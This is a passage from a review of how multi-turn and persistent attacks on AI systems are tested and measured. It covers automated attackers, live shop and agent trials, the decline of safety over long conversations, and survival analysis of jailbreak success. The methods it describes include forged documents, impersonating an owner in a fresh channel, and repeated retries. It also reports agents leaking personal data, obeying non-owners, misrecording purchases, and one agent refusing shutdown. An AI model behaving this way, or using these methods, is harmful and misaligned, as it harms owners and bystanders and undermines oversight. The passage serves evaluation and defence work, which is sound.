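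When a test should stop depends on the kind of user it simulates. A simulated attack can end the first time it succeeds, but a test that measures trough duration for a user in crisis has to continue the conversation after the system's first failure.

*RedCodeAgent* (2025) describes a more elaborate attacker, aimed at AI systems that write and run code. The attacker stores its past successes and looks up the most similar ones when it receives a new goal. It has a maximum number of actions, and for evaluation it uses sandboxes, which are sealed-off environments where code can run without causing damage. The stored successes make the test more realistic, since human attackers learn too, but they also change the attacker as it works through the goals, so results could depend on the order of the goals.

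*MultiBreak* used a similar loop to produce its dialogues, but its writing models learned between rounds, and the finished dialogues stayed fixed. A live loop takes more computing time for each model tested, but it can respond to that model's refusals.

Automated attackers can run continuously at low cost and repeat thousands of attempts after every update. In early 2025, Pfister and colleagues judged that automated attacks were less varied than people's and that it was difficult to tell which had worked. Automated attackers have since become useful. OpenAI's automated red-teaming of GPT-5.6 produced the universal jailbreak that the company then used to test its safeguards. An attacker model can still drift from its goal, and a mistake in judging whether an attack has worked can end a run too early or too late.

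### Trials in live use

In a live trial, the system does a real job and people can treat it however they like. Anthropic's *Project Vend* began with Claude Sonnet 3.7 running a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. The model, nicknamed Claudius, chose stock, set prices and dealt with staff over Slack, a workplace chat app. Andon Labs, an AI safety evaluation company, did the physical work.

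Staff tried to make Claudius misbehave as soon as they could talk to it. It refused orders for sensitive items and requests for instructions on making harmful substances, but people talked it into giving out discount codes and free goods, including a tungsten cube. After an employee questioned having a staff discount when nearly every customer was staff, Claudius announced that it would end discount codes. Within days it was offering them again. Testers who stopped at the announcement would have counted the problem as fixed.

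In its report on the second phase, also titled *Project Vend* (2025), Anthropic describes newer models, better business tools, and additional shops in New York and London. It also gave Claudius a manager, another AI agent called Seymour Cash. After the manager arrived, discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half. But the manager approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it denied them. It also tripled refunds and doubled store credits, so at least some of the generosity had only shifted from one form to another.

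Anthropic also noticed that the customers, its own staff, were getting tired of pressing Claudius for deals, so discounts may have fallen partly because Claudius faced less pressure. Live trials generally have this problem, because nobody holds the attack constant while the defence improves.

Anthropic lent both versions of its AI-run shop to the newsroom of the *Wall Street Journal* for three weeks in late 2025. According to Joanna Stern's report, republished by To Vima, the first version of Claudius, the AI running it, kept to its rules while only a handful of people could reach it. Then nearly 70 journalists joined the channel. One of them spent hours and more than 140 messages persuading Claudius to adopt communist principles, and it announced a day of free goods. A colleague then invented a company rule requiring it to stop charging. Claudius also bought a PlayStation 5 and a live fish,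 gave them away, and ended up more than $1,000 in debt.

The second version, which had a manager agent, resisted for a while. Then the journalist with the communist plan returned with forged company documents, and both agents eventually accepted that everything should be free. Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested that the long history in the model's context may have made it lose track of its priorities. That is plausible, but the trial didn't include a short history for comparison. Anthropic also said the model had fewer guardrails than the versions its customers use.

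*Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes a later trial that went better, in which about 25 *Fortune* journalists tried to break Vendo, an Andon Labs agent that was buying supplies for a conference. Vendo refused to order firearms and rejected a forged letter on hotel stationery. It also refused to shut itself down and hand control to a human, which is reassuring only if the person asking had no authority to order it.

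Vendo's trouble came from ordinary work. While handling dozens of simultaneous requests, it lost track of orders, recorded purchases it hadn't made, and bought everything the night before the event. The two trials with journalists used different agents, jobs and testers, so we can't conclude from them that agents learned to spot forgeries in between.

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial with much more at stake for the agents' owners. Twenty AI researchers spent two weeks testing six agents that had lasting memory, email accounts, a shared chat server and the ability to run commands on their own machines. Four agents used the model Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. The paper presents eleven main case studies, most of which show agents failing, and five further cases in which an attack failed or an agent behaved unexpectedly.

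Several failures involved people who had no authority over the agent. One agent gave a stranger a list of 124 emails. Another refused a direct request for a Social Security number but then passed on a whole email containing it. Two agents talked to each other for at least nine days after a non-owner started the conversation.

Other cases depended more directly on persistence. One agent had published researchers' names without asking them. One of the researchers complained, then rejected every remedy the agent offered. The agent deleted names from its memory and eventually agreed to leave the server. It said more than a dozen times that it was done responding, but kept responding. However, it refused to erase its whole memory and dropped its plan to leave as soon as its owner told it to stay.

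Testers also succeeded by moving to a new conversation. An agent recognised a researcher posing as its owner and refused to obey. When the same researcher opened a private channel, the agent had no record of the earlier attempt, accepted the false identity and deleted its own memory files. Several researchers had tried impersonation and failed before someone found this gap. In another case, an agent adopted a shared set of rules that a non-owner could keep editing, and later obeyed an edit telling it to remove people from the server.

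Contact between agents sometimes helped. Two of them compared notes and found that the same researcher had made similar requests to both. One had refused, and the one that had complied said it would stop. This is a small example of a defence that works across conversations, although in a different test the same two agents reassured each other using the same unreliable evidence.

Shapira and colleagues neither tried to estimate failure rates nor documented every unsuccessful attempt, so their cases show that these failures can happen but not how many tries each one takes. The agents also ran on early, often faulty software. As with *Project Vend*, the trial is valuable mainly because it turned up failures that the designers of a scripted test might never have thought to include. Such trials take staff time and money, and they sometimes cause trouble for bystanders. In a follow-up after the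 two weeks, an agent emailed its contacts a false accusation against a fictional person, and real people received the messages.

### Matching methods to persistence

The table shows how well each method usually reproduces the four kinds of sustained manipulation. Testers can design a test that does more than its row shows.

| Method | Many turns | Many fresh attempts | Sessions linked by memory | Many users |
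|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted dialogues | Yes, but the user can't react | Yes, by rerunning the script | Only with memories written in advance | No |
| Expert testers | Yes | Some, as time allows | Yes, if the system has memory and the test lasts long enough | A small team can share findings |
| Competitions and games | Only if the game continues one conversation | Yes | Rarely | Yes |
| Automated attackers | Yes, up to the turn limit | Yes, up to the retry limit | Only if the target keeps its memory between runs | Partly, if the attacker reuses past successes |
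| Live trials | Yes | Yes, but often uncounted | Yes | Yes, usually on a small scale |

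## Whether safety declines over a long conversation

People often say that a chatbot's safeguards wear down as a conversation goes on. If so, a customer who asks the shop's assistant for a discount forty times in one chat has a better chance with the fortieth request than with the first. OpenAI has acknowledged that its own safeguards can weaken in long conversations. The claim combines three premises:

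1. Systems are mostly safe at the first turn.
2. They are less safe at later turns.
3. The accumulated context causes the fall, rather than the extra tries that a longer conversation allows or an attacker who gets better along the way.

The third premise matters in practice because it affects whether the shop could recover much of the lost safety by moving every customer to a fresh chat after twenty messages. This could work if context is the cause, but if extra tries are the cause, it would achieve nothing because the customer would keep trying in the new chat.

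### Safety at the first turn

The first premise holds for some models and some opening messages. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (Salmani and Lewis, 2026) reports that when three models with downloadable weights were sent harmful requests, 85–100% of their first replies were safe. *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026), a Cisco report, tested 15 closed models with 2,006 single-message attacks each. The attacks succeeded 2.19% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 and 64.91% of the time against Amazon's Nova Micro.

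Models' first replies are less safe on medical questions. Sheoran and Hao (2026), in *MultiTurnPSB*, put 466 questions that a patient might ask to GPT-4.1-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5. By their strict standard, about a third of each model's first replies were unsafe. GPT-4.1-mini did worst on requests for a diagnosis, such as what blurred vision and a headache might mean, where 69.7% of its first replies were unsafe.

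A skilled attacker may not need a second message. *Replicating TEMPEST at Scale* (Young, 2025) tested ten models that were then at or near the frontier against TEMPEST, an automated attack that pursues several conversations at once. The attack succeeded on 96–100% of the harmful requests for six of them. Mistral Large 3 complied after an average of 1.0 turns, so it had almost no first-turn safety that could decline over a longer conversation.

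### Safety at later turns

Salmani and Lewis, of Ontario Tech University, studied much longer conversations than most researchers do. They had a second copy of each model play a persistent user, the "shadow user", with a fixed harmful aim. The aim was either to get medical advice that should come from a professional or to get dangerous information about building weapons. The safety classifier Llama Guard 4 labelled every message safe or unsafe.

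Conversation length was measured by "depth", the number of messages after the opening request. The model's sixth reply is at depth 11, and its 51st is at depth 101.

For short conversations, they built ten complete trees for each model and prompt. The model wrote two replies to the opening request, the shadow user wrote two responses to each of those, and both sides kept branching until depth 11, where each tree contained 2,048 conversations. Trees grow too quickly to continue much further, so for long conversations they sampled 2,500 unbranched conversations per model and prompt, each to depth 101.

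| Model | Request | Safe at first reply | Safe at sixth reply | Safe at 51st reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | Medical | 90% | 46% | 28% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Weapons | 100% | 55% | 38% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Medical | 100% | 43% | 22% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Weapons | 100% | 61% | 44% |
| Gemma-4-26B | Medical | 85% | 38% | 15% |
| Gemma-4-26B | Weapons | 100% | 52% | 36% |

Most of the decline comes early. On the medical request, GPT-OSS-20B lost 44 percentage points over five replies and another 18 over the next 45. The trees contain only 20 first replies for each model and prompt, and conversations in the same tree share many messages, so the figures are less precise than the number of conversations suggests. But the decline is large in all six rows.

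The study covers only two requests and three fairly small models, which ran without the other layers of a deployed system. Nobody checked Llama Guard's labels against a second classifier or a human reviewer. Salmani and Lewis present the results as proof that such a decline can happen and do not estimate how common it is.

Some larger models instead become safer as the conversation continues. Sheoran and Hao had GPT-4o-mini follow each patient question with three more messages, written during the conversation to get harmful medical information. GPT-4.1-mini's rate of unsafe replies rose from 34.8% at the first turn to 77.7% at the second, then stayed near that level, reaching 78.8% at the fourth. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate fell from 31.8% to 4.1% over the same four turns. Claude explicitly pointed out the manipulation in 0.9% of its first replies and 38.8% of its fourth.

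Claude's improvement may depend on a weak attacker. The attacker, GPT-4o-mini, only restated the request in about half of its first follow-ups. When Sheoran and Hao used Claude Sonnet 4.5 as both attacker and target, the share of unsafe replies rose from 32.8% to 49.4% at the second turn. The later turns of that test are unusable because the attacker increasingly refused to write attacks, and the software sent its refusals to the target as if a user had written them. GPT-4o-mini was also the judge throughout, and it scored each reply without seeing the earlier conversation.

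The same study includes a defence in which a classifier checks the whole conversation for harmful intent and, if it finds any, adds a warning to the user's message before GPT-4.1-mini answers. This cut unsafe replies at turn 4 from 78.8% to 26.6%. At that turn the classifier identified the correct type of harm less than half the time, but a warning about the wrong harm still seemed to help. The defence also wrongly flagged 45% of 100 harmless prompts, or 16% when Claude was the classifier. Those prompts were written to look dangerous, so ordinary patients would probably set off fewer false alarms.

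Conley and Chang's comparison of single-message and multi-turn attacks also points in both directions:

| Model | Single-message attack success | Multi-turn attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.15% | 88.30% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% |

The models' ranking changes a lot between the single-message and multi-turn tests. GPT-5.4 was among the best in the first but only tenth of 15 in the second. Nova 2 Lite and Grok 4.1 Fast were nearly level in the first test but finished at opposite ends of the second. All three of Amazon's Nova models did better against multi-turn attacks. A setting can matter as much as the length of the conversation. Turning on Grok's reasoning mode cut multi-turn attack success from 88.30% to 43.47%. Young found a similar drop for Kimi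 K2, from 97% to 42%.

Conley and Chang describe their analysis as comparative, not causal. The single-message and multi-turn tests used different attacks, so a model's two scores can differ for reasons unrelated to conversation length. They also tested the models without the filters and instructions of a finished product. Cisco sells security products, so it has a commercial interest in alarming results, though the Amazon results don't obviously serve that interest.

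A falling safety score can also reflect different problems. In *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a set of Japanese medical conversations, the median score fell from about 9.5 to 5.5 over three turns. *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI* (2026) used simulated children who kept asking follow-up questions. Some models' replies also got worse, mainly because they became generic refusals and offered less emotional support, but harmful content did not generally increase. An operator would need a different fix for this than for a rise in harmful content.

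### Extra tries

A longer conversation gives a customer more chances to get an unsafe reply, as repeated fresh attempts do, even if the assistant never becomes more likely to give one. But if every reply had the same independent chance of being unsafe, the share of safe replies would stay flat as the conversation went on. Salmani and Lewis measured individual replies and found that this share fell steeply, so independent tries alone can't explain their result.

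However, these figures include replies given after a conversation's first unsafe reply. Suppose each conversation that is still safe has a 10% chance of failing at the next reply, and that a conversation stays unsafe once it has failed. At the sixth reply, 0.9⁶, or about 53%, of conversations would still be safe. That is close to the middle of the observed range, even though the chance of a first failure stayed the same at every reply.

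Under the same assumptions, less than 1% of replies would be safe by the 51st reply, but Salmani and Lewis observed 15–44%. Some conversations must therefore return to safe replies after a failure, or some must be much harder to break than others. Survival curves, which follow each conversation only until its first failure, would show more clearly whether resistance weakens.

In the TEMPEST replication, the attack program could run up to six conversations for each request, with up to five turns in each. The reported average of 22.7 turns for MiniMax M2 must therefore combine several conversations. The final success rates measure what a well-resourced attacker can do across repeated attempts, so they can't be used to tell whether a model is weaker at turn five than at turn one. DeepSeek V3.1 both wrote the attacks and judged them, and a second judge agreed with it on 78.8% of a sample that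 Young checked.

*MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the number of tries matters by running five published multi-turn attacks under two budgets. The larger budget kept each attack's original settings and allowed up to 50 exchanges with the target. The smaller one allowed ten exchanges, at most three retries per turn and no restarts. Against GPT-5, the smaller budget cut one attack's success rate from 81.1% to 45.9% and another's from 56.6% to 31.8%. The success rate of a third attack, which escalates gradually within a conversation, barely changed (24.1% to 24.8%).

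The measured success rates also depended on the choice of judge. One attack's success rate on GPT-5 fell from 71.1% to 12.0% when three judges had to agree that it had worked. With both the tight budget and the three-judge requirement, the best attack still succeeded 25.2% of the time against GPT-5 and 67.3% against the older GPT-4o. Zhang and colleagues show that extra search explains much of the success of some attacks, but multi-turn attacks don't depend on it entirely.

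### A stronger attacker

An attacker who reads the model's replies can choose better messages later on. In the Ontario Tech study, the shadow user might have become more aggressive as the conversation went on, so Salmani and Lewis scored the shadow user's messages separately from the model's replies. Llama Guard labelled a growing share of the shadow user's messages safe, while the model's replies continued to get less safe. After depth 30–40, the share of safe shadow-user messages stayed near or above half for much of the conversation.

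The decline therefore didn't happen because requests became more openly harmful. But a message can look harmless and still be effective, as when a user asks the model to expand on its previous answer. The messages may also have become milder because the shadow user drifted into cooperative talk, as an attacker model did during long conversations in *ADVERSA* (2026). If so, the model became less safe even as the attack weakened.

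The attacker and the target had the same weights in each test, so no model faced a more capable attacker. The three models therefore faced different attackers, and the results can't be used to rank them.

Sheoran and Hao measured the attacker's contribution more directly by varying how the follow-up messages were written. With fixed follow-ups, 58.6% of GPT-4.1-mini's replies were unsafe at turn 4. The share was 59.7% when the attacker could reword the messages but had to use the same tactics in the same order, and 78.8% when it could choose its tactics freely. All these conversations had four turns, so the 19-point difference between the last two came from the attacker's choices, not the conversation's length.

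Even with fixed follow-ups, unsafe replies rose from 34.5% to 58.6%. The later messages added urgency, false claims of authority and emotional pressure. A patient who put all of that into the first message might have gotten unsafe replies just as often.

Ha, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *One-Shot is Enough*, compressed the human red-teamers' dialogues in MHJ into single messages and tried them on four models, all now old. The single messages succeeded 70.6–95.9% of the time, depending on the model, and beat the original conversations by as much as 17.5 percentage points. *David vs. Goliath* (2026) found a smaller difference in the opposite direction. Its attackers, trained against an AI agent, reached a peak success rate of 73.1% with one message and 77.4% with up to three turns.

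The comparison in Ha and colleagues somewhat favours the single messages. They wrote three versions of each message and counted the best, while each original conversation got one try. They also started from conversations that had already worked for human attackers, who may have needed the back-and-forth to find an effective approach. Their results show that a known attack can work as a single message, but not that attackers would have found it as easily without a conversation.

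Song and colleagues found that longer dialogues succeeded more often than single messages written for the same harmful aims. But one program wrote the single messages and others wrote the dialogues, so the difference may reflect the programs' skill as well as the number of turns.

### The effect of earlier messages

Researchers can test the third premise by changing the history and seeing whether the result changes. In *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons*, Wei, Lee and Erichson (2026) replayed only the later messages of an attack in a new conversation, with the target writing fresh replies. In their largest sample of successful five-turn attacks, about half the attacker's messages were enough, on average, to make the same progress. When they continued failed attacks, the attacks did better with a shortened history than with the full one.

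These results count against the idea that each extra message weakens the model a little more. They may understate how much history an attack needs, because the researchers tried several lengths and kept the shortest that worked, which made a chance success more likely. For most of the longer attacks, the last message alone was not enough, so some of the earlier conversation mattered.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *State-Dependent Safety Failures in Multi-Turn Language Model Interaction*, kept the final request fixed and changed the conversation before it. The models complied less often when the researchers shuffled the history, cut it or inserted refusals, so the wording of the final request can't explain the difference. However, these were older models, and the conversations had been built to draw out harmful answers.

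DelusionEval, which replays real users' conversations, gives similar evidence. The model failed to discourage self-harm more often when the history was longer. This is some of the best evidence that context matters, because no attacker can improve during the test and the model gets only one try at each reply.

When Moore and colleagues also controlled for how often the original chatbot had already shown the same behaviour, 100 extra messages raised the rate of delusional replies by about four percentage points and lowered the rate of replies discouraging harm by about four points. The extra messages had no clear effect on sycophancy or on helping the user do harm. A long history is available only late in a conversation, when the user may be in a worse state. If the tests without extra history included more early moments, as the paper's description suggests, part of the difference may come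 from the user's state.

Conversation length alone has no consistent effect on safety. *When Refusals Fail* (2025) tested AI agents with very long contexts and found that refusal rates shifted unpredictably, rising in some models. The content of the earlier messages probably matters more than their number.

### Consistency and changing beliefs

One proposed explanation is that models tend to stay consistent with their own earlier replies. A language model produces text that fits what came before, so a concession such as the shop assistant's 5% discount can lead to further concessions, while a history full of refusals makes another refusal more likely. Consistency would therefore make some conversations less safe and others safer. That fits the effect of the inserted refusals, and perhaps also the way GPT-4.1-mini and Claude diverged.

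Earlier bad behaviour isn't always enough to make a model misbehave again, however. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) placed harmful answers in the history as if the model had written them. Without any cue to continue in the same way, the misbehaviour carried over to at most 4.8% of later answers. An explicit instruction to continue the pattern had a much stronger effect. Persistent users often ask for more of the same, so a model's consistency with its earlier answers may still matter in practice, but it seems to need such a cue. The compressed attacks also worked without any earlier replies from the model, so a jailbreak doesn't require an earlier concession.

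Another explanation is that a long discussion changes the positions a model takes. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, asked models about moral dilemmas and safety-related requests, had them debate another model for ten rounds, and asked again. GPT-5 changed its stated position in 54.7% of cases and Claude Sonnet 4 in 24.9%. In tests of which action a model would choose, each model changed its choice in about 40% of cases. When one model set out to persuade another, stated positions changed early, but actions kept changing as the conversation grew longer.

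These changes didn't necessarily make the models less safe. For the safety questions, the researchers picked requests that one model accepted and the other refused, so a debate could also persuade the more permissive model to refuse. In separate reading tests, hiding the sentences most relevant to a question didn't consistently reduce the change in a model's position. Geng and colleagues say the mechanism remains unclear. The evidence therefore supports "belief shift" better as a description of what models do in long contexts than as an explanation of why their safeguards fail.

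### What a decisive experiment would hold equal

A decisive experiment would send the same final request to the same model after different conversation histories. In the shop, the final request could be the customer's fortieth request for a discount, worded to make sense on its own. The table lists five histories that would help distinguish the possible causes.

| History before the request | What it tests |
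|---|---|
| None | The starting point for comparison |
| Unrelated chat of the same length | The effect of length alone |
| The customer's earlier messages, with neutral replies | The effect of the user's pressure |
| The same messages, with replies that make small concessions | The added effect of the model's concessions |
| The same messages, with replies that refuse | Whether earlier refusals protect the model |

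*What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) used a similar method for ordinary tasks. It replayed users' messages but replaced all the model's earlier replies with the word "Acknowledged". Because that also shortens the history, the researchers added a control for length. A safety version of the test would need the same control, the same number of samples for each history, and a judge who sees only the final request and reply, so that the earlier conversation doesn't influence the verdict.

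A second comparison would test whether a conversation gives an attacker any advantage beyond extra tries. Two equally skilled attackers would each get forty messages and could learn from every reply. One would stay in a single conversation, while the other would start a new one for every message. If the first attacker succeeded more often, the shop would have a reason to cut long chats short. If they did equally well, the shop would do better to limit how many times each customer can try.

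## Measuring how often and how soon a system fails

To choose between shorter chats and fewer retries, the shop's owner needs to know how the risk adds up. The simplest case is a message that wins a discount with the same chance *p* every time a customer sends it in a fresh conversation. If the attempts are independent, all *k* of them fail with chance (1 − p)ᵏ, so the chance of at least one success is

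1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

With p = 2% and k = 50, that is about 64%.

The formula works for a single request, but when *p* is an average over requests of uneven difficulty, it overestimates the share that will succeed after repeated attempts. Suppose half the requests never work and the other half work 4% of the time, so that 2% of attempts succeed overall. Fifty attempts at each will then succeed on about 87% of the vulnerable requests, or 44% of all requests. After 500 attempts, the formula predicts near-certain success, but the true figure can't rise above 50%.

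The average is still the right number for predicting a total. If 10,000 customers each send one message, with the messages spread evenly over the requests, the shop should expect about 200 bad replies either way.

The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a test by the security firm Gray Swan on a model that Anthropic has since replaced. Strong prompt injections succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the last two figures would be about 38% and 99%. The measured rates are lower, probably because some attacks were much harder to pull off than others. Prompt injections come from outsiders, but the same arithmetic applies to attacks by users.

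### How success grows with the number of attempts

In 2024, one research group studying mathematics problems and another studying jailbreaks found the same regularity. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, summarise it as

−log(success rate after k attempts) ≈ a · k⁻ᵇ

where *a* and *b* depend on the model and the test. Once most requests have fallen, the left-hand side is close to the share still unbroken. This is a power law, meaning that each tenfold increase in attempts multiplies that share by roughly the same factor. With b = 0.3 the factor is a half. If 40% of requests are unbroken after 100 attempts, about 20% remain after 1,000 and 10% after 10,000.

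A power-law decline in the average chance that a request stays unbroken is surprisingly slow, because the chance for any single request shrinks exponentially. It is (1 − p)ᵏ after *k* attempts, where *p* is the chance that one attempt succeeds. Schaeffer and colleagues checked 159 harmful prompts on several models, all now old, and each prompt followed the exponential pattern. The average falls more slowly because a few requests have a tiny *p*. After a hundred attempts the easy requests have been broken, and new successes come from requests that work about one time in a hundred. After ten thousand, they come from requests that work about one time in ten thousand. The researchers prove that a power law with exponent *b* requires the density of requests near p = 0 to behave like pᵇ⁻¹. Llama 3 8B had no such cluster of very hard requests, and its attack success rate rose faster than a power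 law.

This explanation helps testers who can't run thousands of attempts. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) shows why extending a straight line through early results on a logarithmic plot gives poor predictions. The points reuse the same samples, so they aren't independent, and the early trend may differ from the later one. The researchers instead estimate how difficulty varies across requests and make more attempts at the hardest ones, which determine the long-run curve.

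Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, similarly predict the share of requests still unbroken after *N* attempts by multiplying the share unbroken after *n* attempts by (n/N)ᵇ. From 100 attempts per request, they predicted attack success rates at 1,000 with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method. The ranking of attack methods can also reverse as attempts increase. Against GPT-4.1-mini, one method had a lower success rate than another on the first attempt but a higher one by the fifteenth.

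In the newest work, *Escaping Alignment*, Biroli (2026) disputes the power law itself. He made 10,000 attempts at each of 400 harmful requests on two small Qwen models. The exponent *b*, which would be constant under a power law, rose from about 0.1 after two attempts to above 2 somewhere between 100 and 1,000. A power law fitted to the early attempts would therefore overstate how safe these models are against a very persistent attacker.

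Biroli's alternative assumes that the logarithm of each request's success chance roughly follows a bell curve. It was fitted to 100 altered versions of each request, with 300 responses to each version. It predicted the share of requests still unbroken after up to 10,000 attempts to within a factor of about 1.2. Feng and colleagues' method was off by a factor of 1.7 on one model and nearly 2 on the other. Another group had reported in 2026 that growth eventually becomes exponential. Biroli attributes this to small test sets, because once only one very hard request is left, the curve depends on that request alone.

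The shape of Biroli's curve is more trustworthy than its height, which depends heavily on the automated judge used. One judge flagged 4.4% of the responses as unsafe, and another flagged 0.3% of the same responses. A human check agreed with only 14% of the first judge's flags and 79% of the second's. The predictions held up under both judges. Most of the attempts added random noise to the model's internal representation of the request, which a customer of a hosted product can't do, but Biroli found the same structure with small random changes to the text.

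All these methods assume that repeating an attempt doesn't change its chance of success. They can therefore underestimate the risk from an attacker who learns from refusals and overestimate the risk from one whose account gets banned.

### Time to the first failure

Success rates show how many requests fall within a budget but hide when they fall. Survival analysis, which statisticians developed for questions such as how long patients live after treatment, adds the timing. Let *T* be the turn or attempt at which a system first fails. The survival function is the chance of getting past turn *t* without a failure, and the hazard is the chance of failing at turn *t* given no failure before it:

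S(t) = Pr(T > t)

h(t) = Pr(T = t | T ≥ t)

A conversation survives three turns only if it survives each of them, so S(3) = (1 − h(1)) · (1 − h(2)) · (1 − h(3)), and so on for later turns. The median time to failure is the first turn at which survival drops to 50% or below. With a constant hazard of 2%, that is the 35th turn.

Real conversations often end before the system fails. Statisticians call these conversations censored, because nobody knows when the system would have failed. The table shows results for 100 hypothetical customers who press the shop's assistant for up to five turns.

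| Turn | Not yet failed | First failures | Leave without a failure | Hazard | Survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 10 | 10 | 10% | 90% |
| 2 | 80 | 8 | 12 | 10% | 81% |
| 3 | 60 | 12 | 8 | 20% | 64.8% |
| 4 | 40 | 10 | 10 | 25% | 48.6% |
| 5 | 20 | 2 | 18 (test ends) | 10% | 43.7% |

The assistant fails in 42 of the 100 conversations, but 42% is too low as a failure rate because it assumes the assistant would have held firm through turn 5 with every user who left early. Excluding the 40 early leavers gives 42 out of 60, or 70%, which is too high. The survival column uses the Kaplan–Meier estimate, the standard method for censored data, which includes each conversation for as long as it lasts. It gives a 56% chance of failure within five turns. The median time to failure is turn 4.

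The estimate assumes that conversations that end early would have faced the same hazard as those that continue. This can easily be false, for example when a safety classifier ends the most dangerous conversations. The remaining ones will then make the underlying model look more robust than it is.

The hazard can fall even when no request becomes harder. In the earlier example, where half the requests can never succeed, it drops from 2% on the first attempt to below 0.5% on the 51st, because most of the requests that can succeed already have. The same effect could make a system appear to become more resistant under attack.

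*Helpful to a Fault* (Talokar, Tarun and colleagues, 2026) applies these methods to harmful help from AI agents. An automated attacker tries up to ten plans per task, with up to ten turns for each, and stops at the first success, so the "time" is the number of plans. Within ten plans, the attacks succeeded on 83–87% of tasks against Qwen3-Next and 26–32% against Claude Sonnet 4.5, depending on whether the prompts named the available tools.

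Talokar and colleagues summarise a curve by adding up the cumulative share of tasks broken after each plan. For the shop's table, the same sum over turns is 10% + 19% + 35.2% + 51.4% + 56.3%, or about 1.7. If all the failures had happened at turn 1, the sum would be 56.3% five times over, or about 2.8, so the measure separates early failure from late failure when the final rates are equal.

The hazard also differed between languages. With Gemini 3 Flash, the hazard in Urdu was between 1.18 and 2.08 times the hazard in English (95% confidence interval). With Qwen3-Next, the hazard was lower in Telugu than in English, seemingly because the agent used its tools less well in Telugu and didn't finish the harmful task. A longer time to failure can therefore reflect incompetence at the task.

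### Unsafe replies and first failures

Many studies report the share of replies that are unsafe at each turn, which is different from the hazard. At turn 4 in the shop's table, the assistant fails in 10 of the 40 conversations where it has not failed before, so the hazard is 25%. It has already failed in 30 others. If all 30 of those customers are still chatting and half of them get another bad reply, 25 of 70 replies are bad, or 36%. If none of them do, the share is 14%.

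Salmani and Lewis's figures for long conversations are shares of this kind. *SaFeR-Steer* (2026) instead uses the Kaplan–Meier method to estimate how soon the first unsafe reply occurs within ten turns. The first failure matters most when the user is an attacker, while later replies matter most when the user is in crisis.

### How soon models abandon correct answers

In *Time-to-Inconsistency*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2025) report the largest study of this kind to use hostile follow-ups. They asked nine models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 700 multiple-choice questions from 39 subjects. When a model's first answer was correct, they challenged it up to eight times, with follow-ups that included simple doubt, rudeness, claims of expertise and suggestions of a wrong answer. They recorded a failure at the first turn where the model abandoned the correct answer, and censored conversations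 without a failure after the eighth follow-up. The data cover 36,951 turns.

The study measures whether models abandon correct answers, not whether they give harmful help. A model might abandon a correct answer to a history question and still refuse to help with a weapon.

Li and colleagues compared three ways of predicting when a conversation would fail. A Cox model multiplies the hazard by a fixed factor for each feature of the conversation, such as its subject. In an accelerated failure time model, each feature stretches or shrinks the time to failure. A random survival forest combines many decision trees. All three ranked conversations well by risk. The best accelerated failure time models correctly predicted which of two conversations would fail sooner 87% of the time, compared with 86–87% for Cox models and 85% for the forest.

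The differences were larger for the predicted probabilities. The average squared error was about 0.18 for the accelerated failure time models and 0.34 for the Cox models. The Cox models assume that each feature's effect is constant over time, which was not true for one of the main features. But one model's error at turn 8 was 0.000. Perfect prediction is unlikely, so the way the final turn was scored probably explains part of the accelerated failure time models' advantage.

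The main feature was drift, a measure of how far the meaning of the user's messages moves. A sudden jump from one message to the next sharply raised the hazard of failure, by a factor of about 4.7 for GPT-4o. Since the follow-ups came from eight templates, a large jump may partly reflect which template came next.

Total drift over the conversation appeared to protect the models, and Li and colleagues suggest that models adapt to a gradually changing discussion. Survivorship is a simpler explanation. Total drift accumulates only while a conversation survives, and models that have withstood several challenges may have been less likely to fail from the start. The paper is also unclear about the role of total drift, because at one point it describes its high-risk group as the conversations with the most total drift. Median survival was about four turns in that group and roughly eight in the low-risk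 group.

The researchers turned their model into an early-warning system that estimates the chance of failure within the next two turns, 1 − S(t + 2)/S(t). In the shop's table, this chance is 40% after turn 2. On 140 conversations held back for testing, the system raised an alert before the failure in 76% of those that failed and gave false alarms in 19% of those that didn't. The median warning came two turns before the failure.

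Nearly two-thirds of those test conversations failed, so most alerts were correct. If failures were rare, most alerts would be false alarms, as they are with detectors for users in crisis.

### Reasoning models under the same pressure

Reasoning models work through a problem at length before answering, which might help them defend a correct answer. In *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) gave nine of these models the same kinds of questions and eight follow-ups in random order. All except Claude 4.5 were significantly steadier than GPT-4o on a score that penalises early failures most.

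The table includes only conversations that began with a correct answer. The last column follows from the paper's counts.

| Model | Wrong answers across all follow-ups | Conversations with at least one wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 1.1% | 5.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 1.5% | 4.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.7% | 13.2% |
| Qwen-3 | 5.0% | 20.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 10.1% | 40.4% |
| Claude 4.5 | 13.7% | 52.3% |

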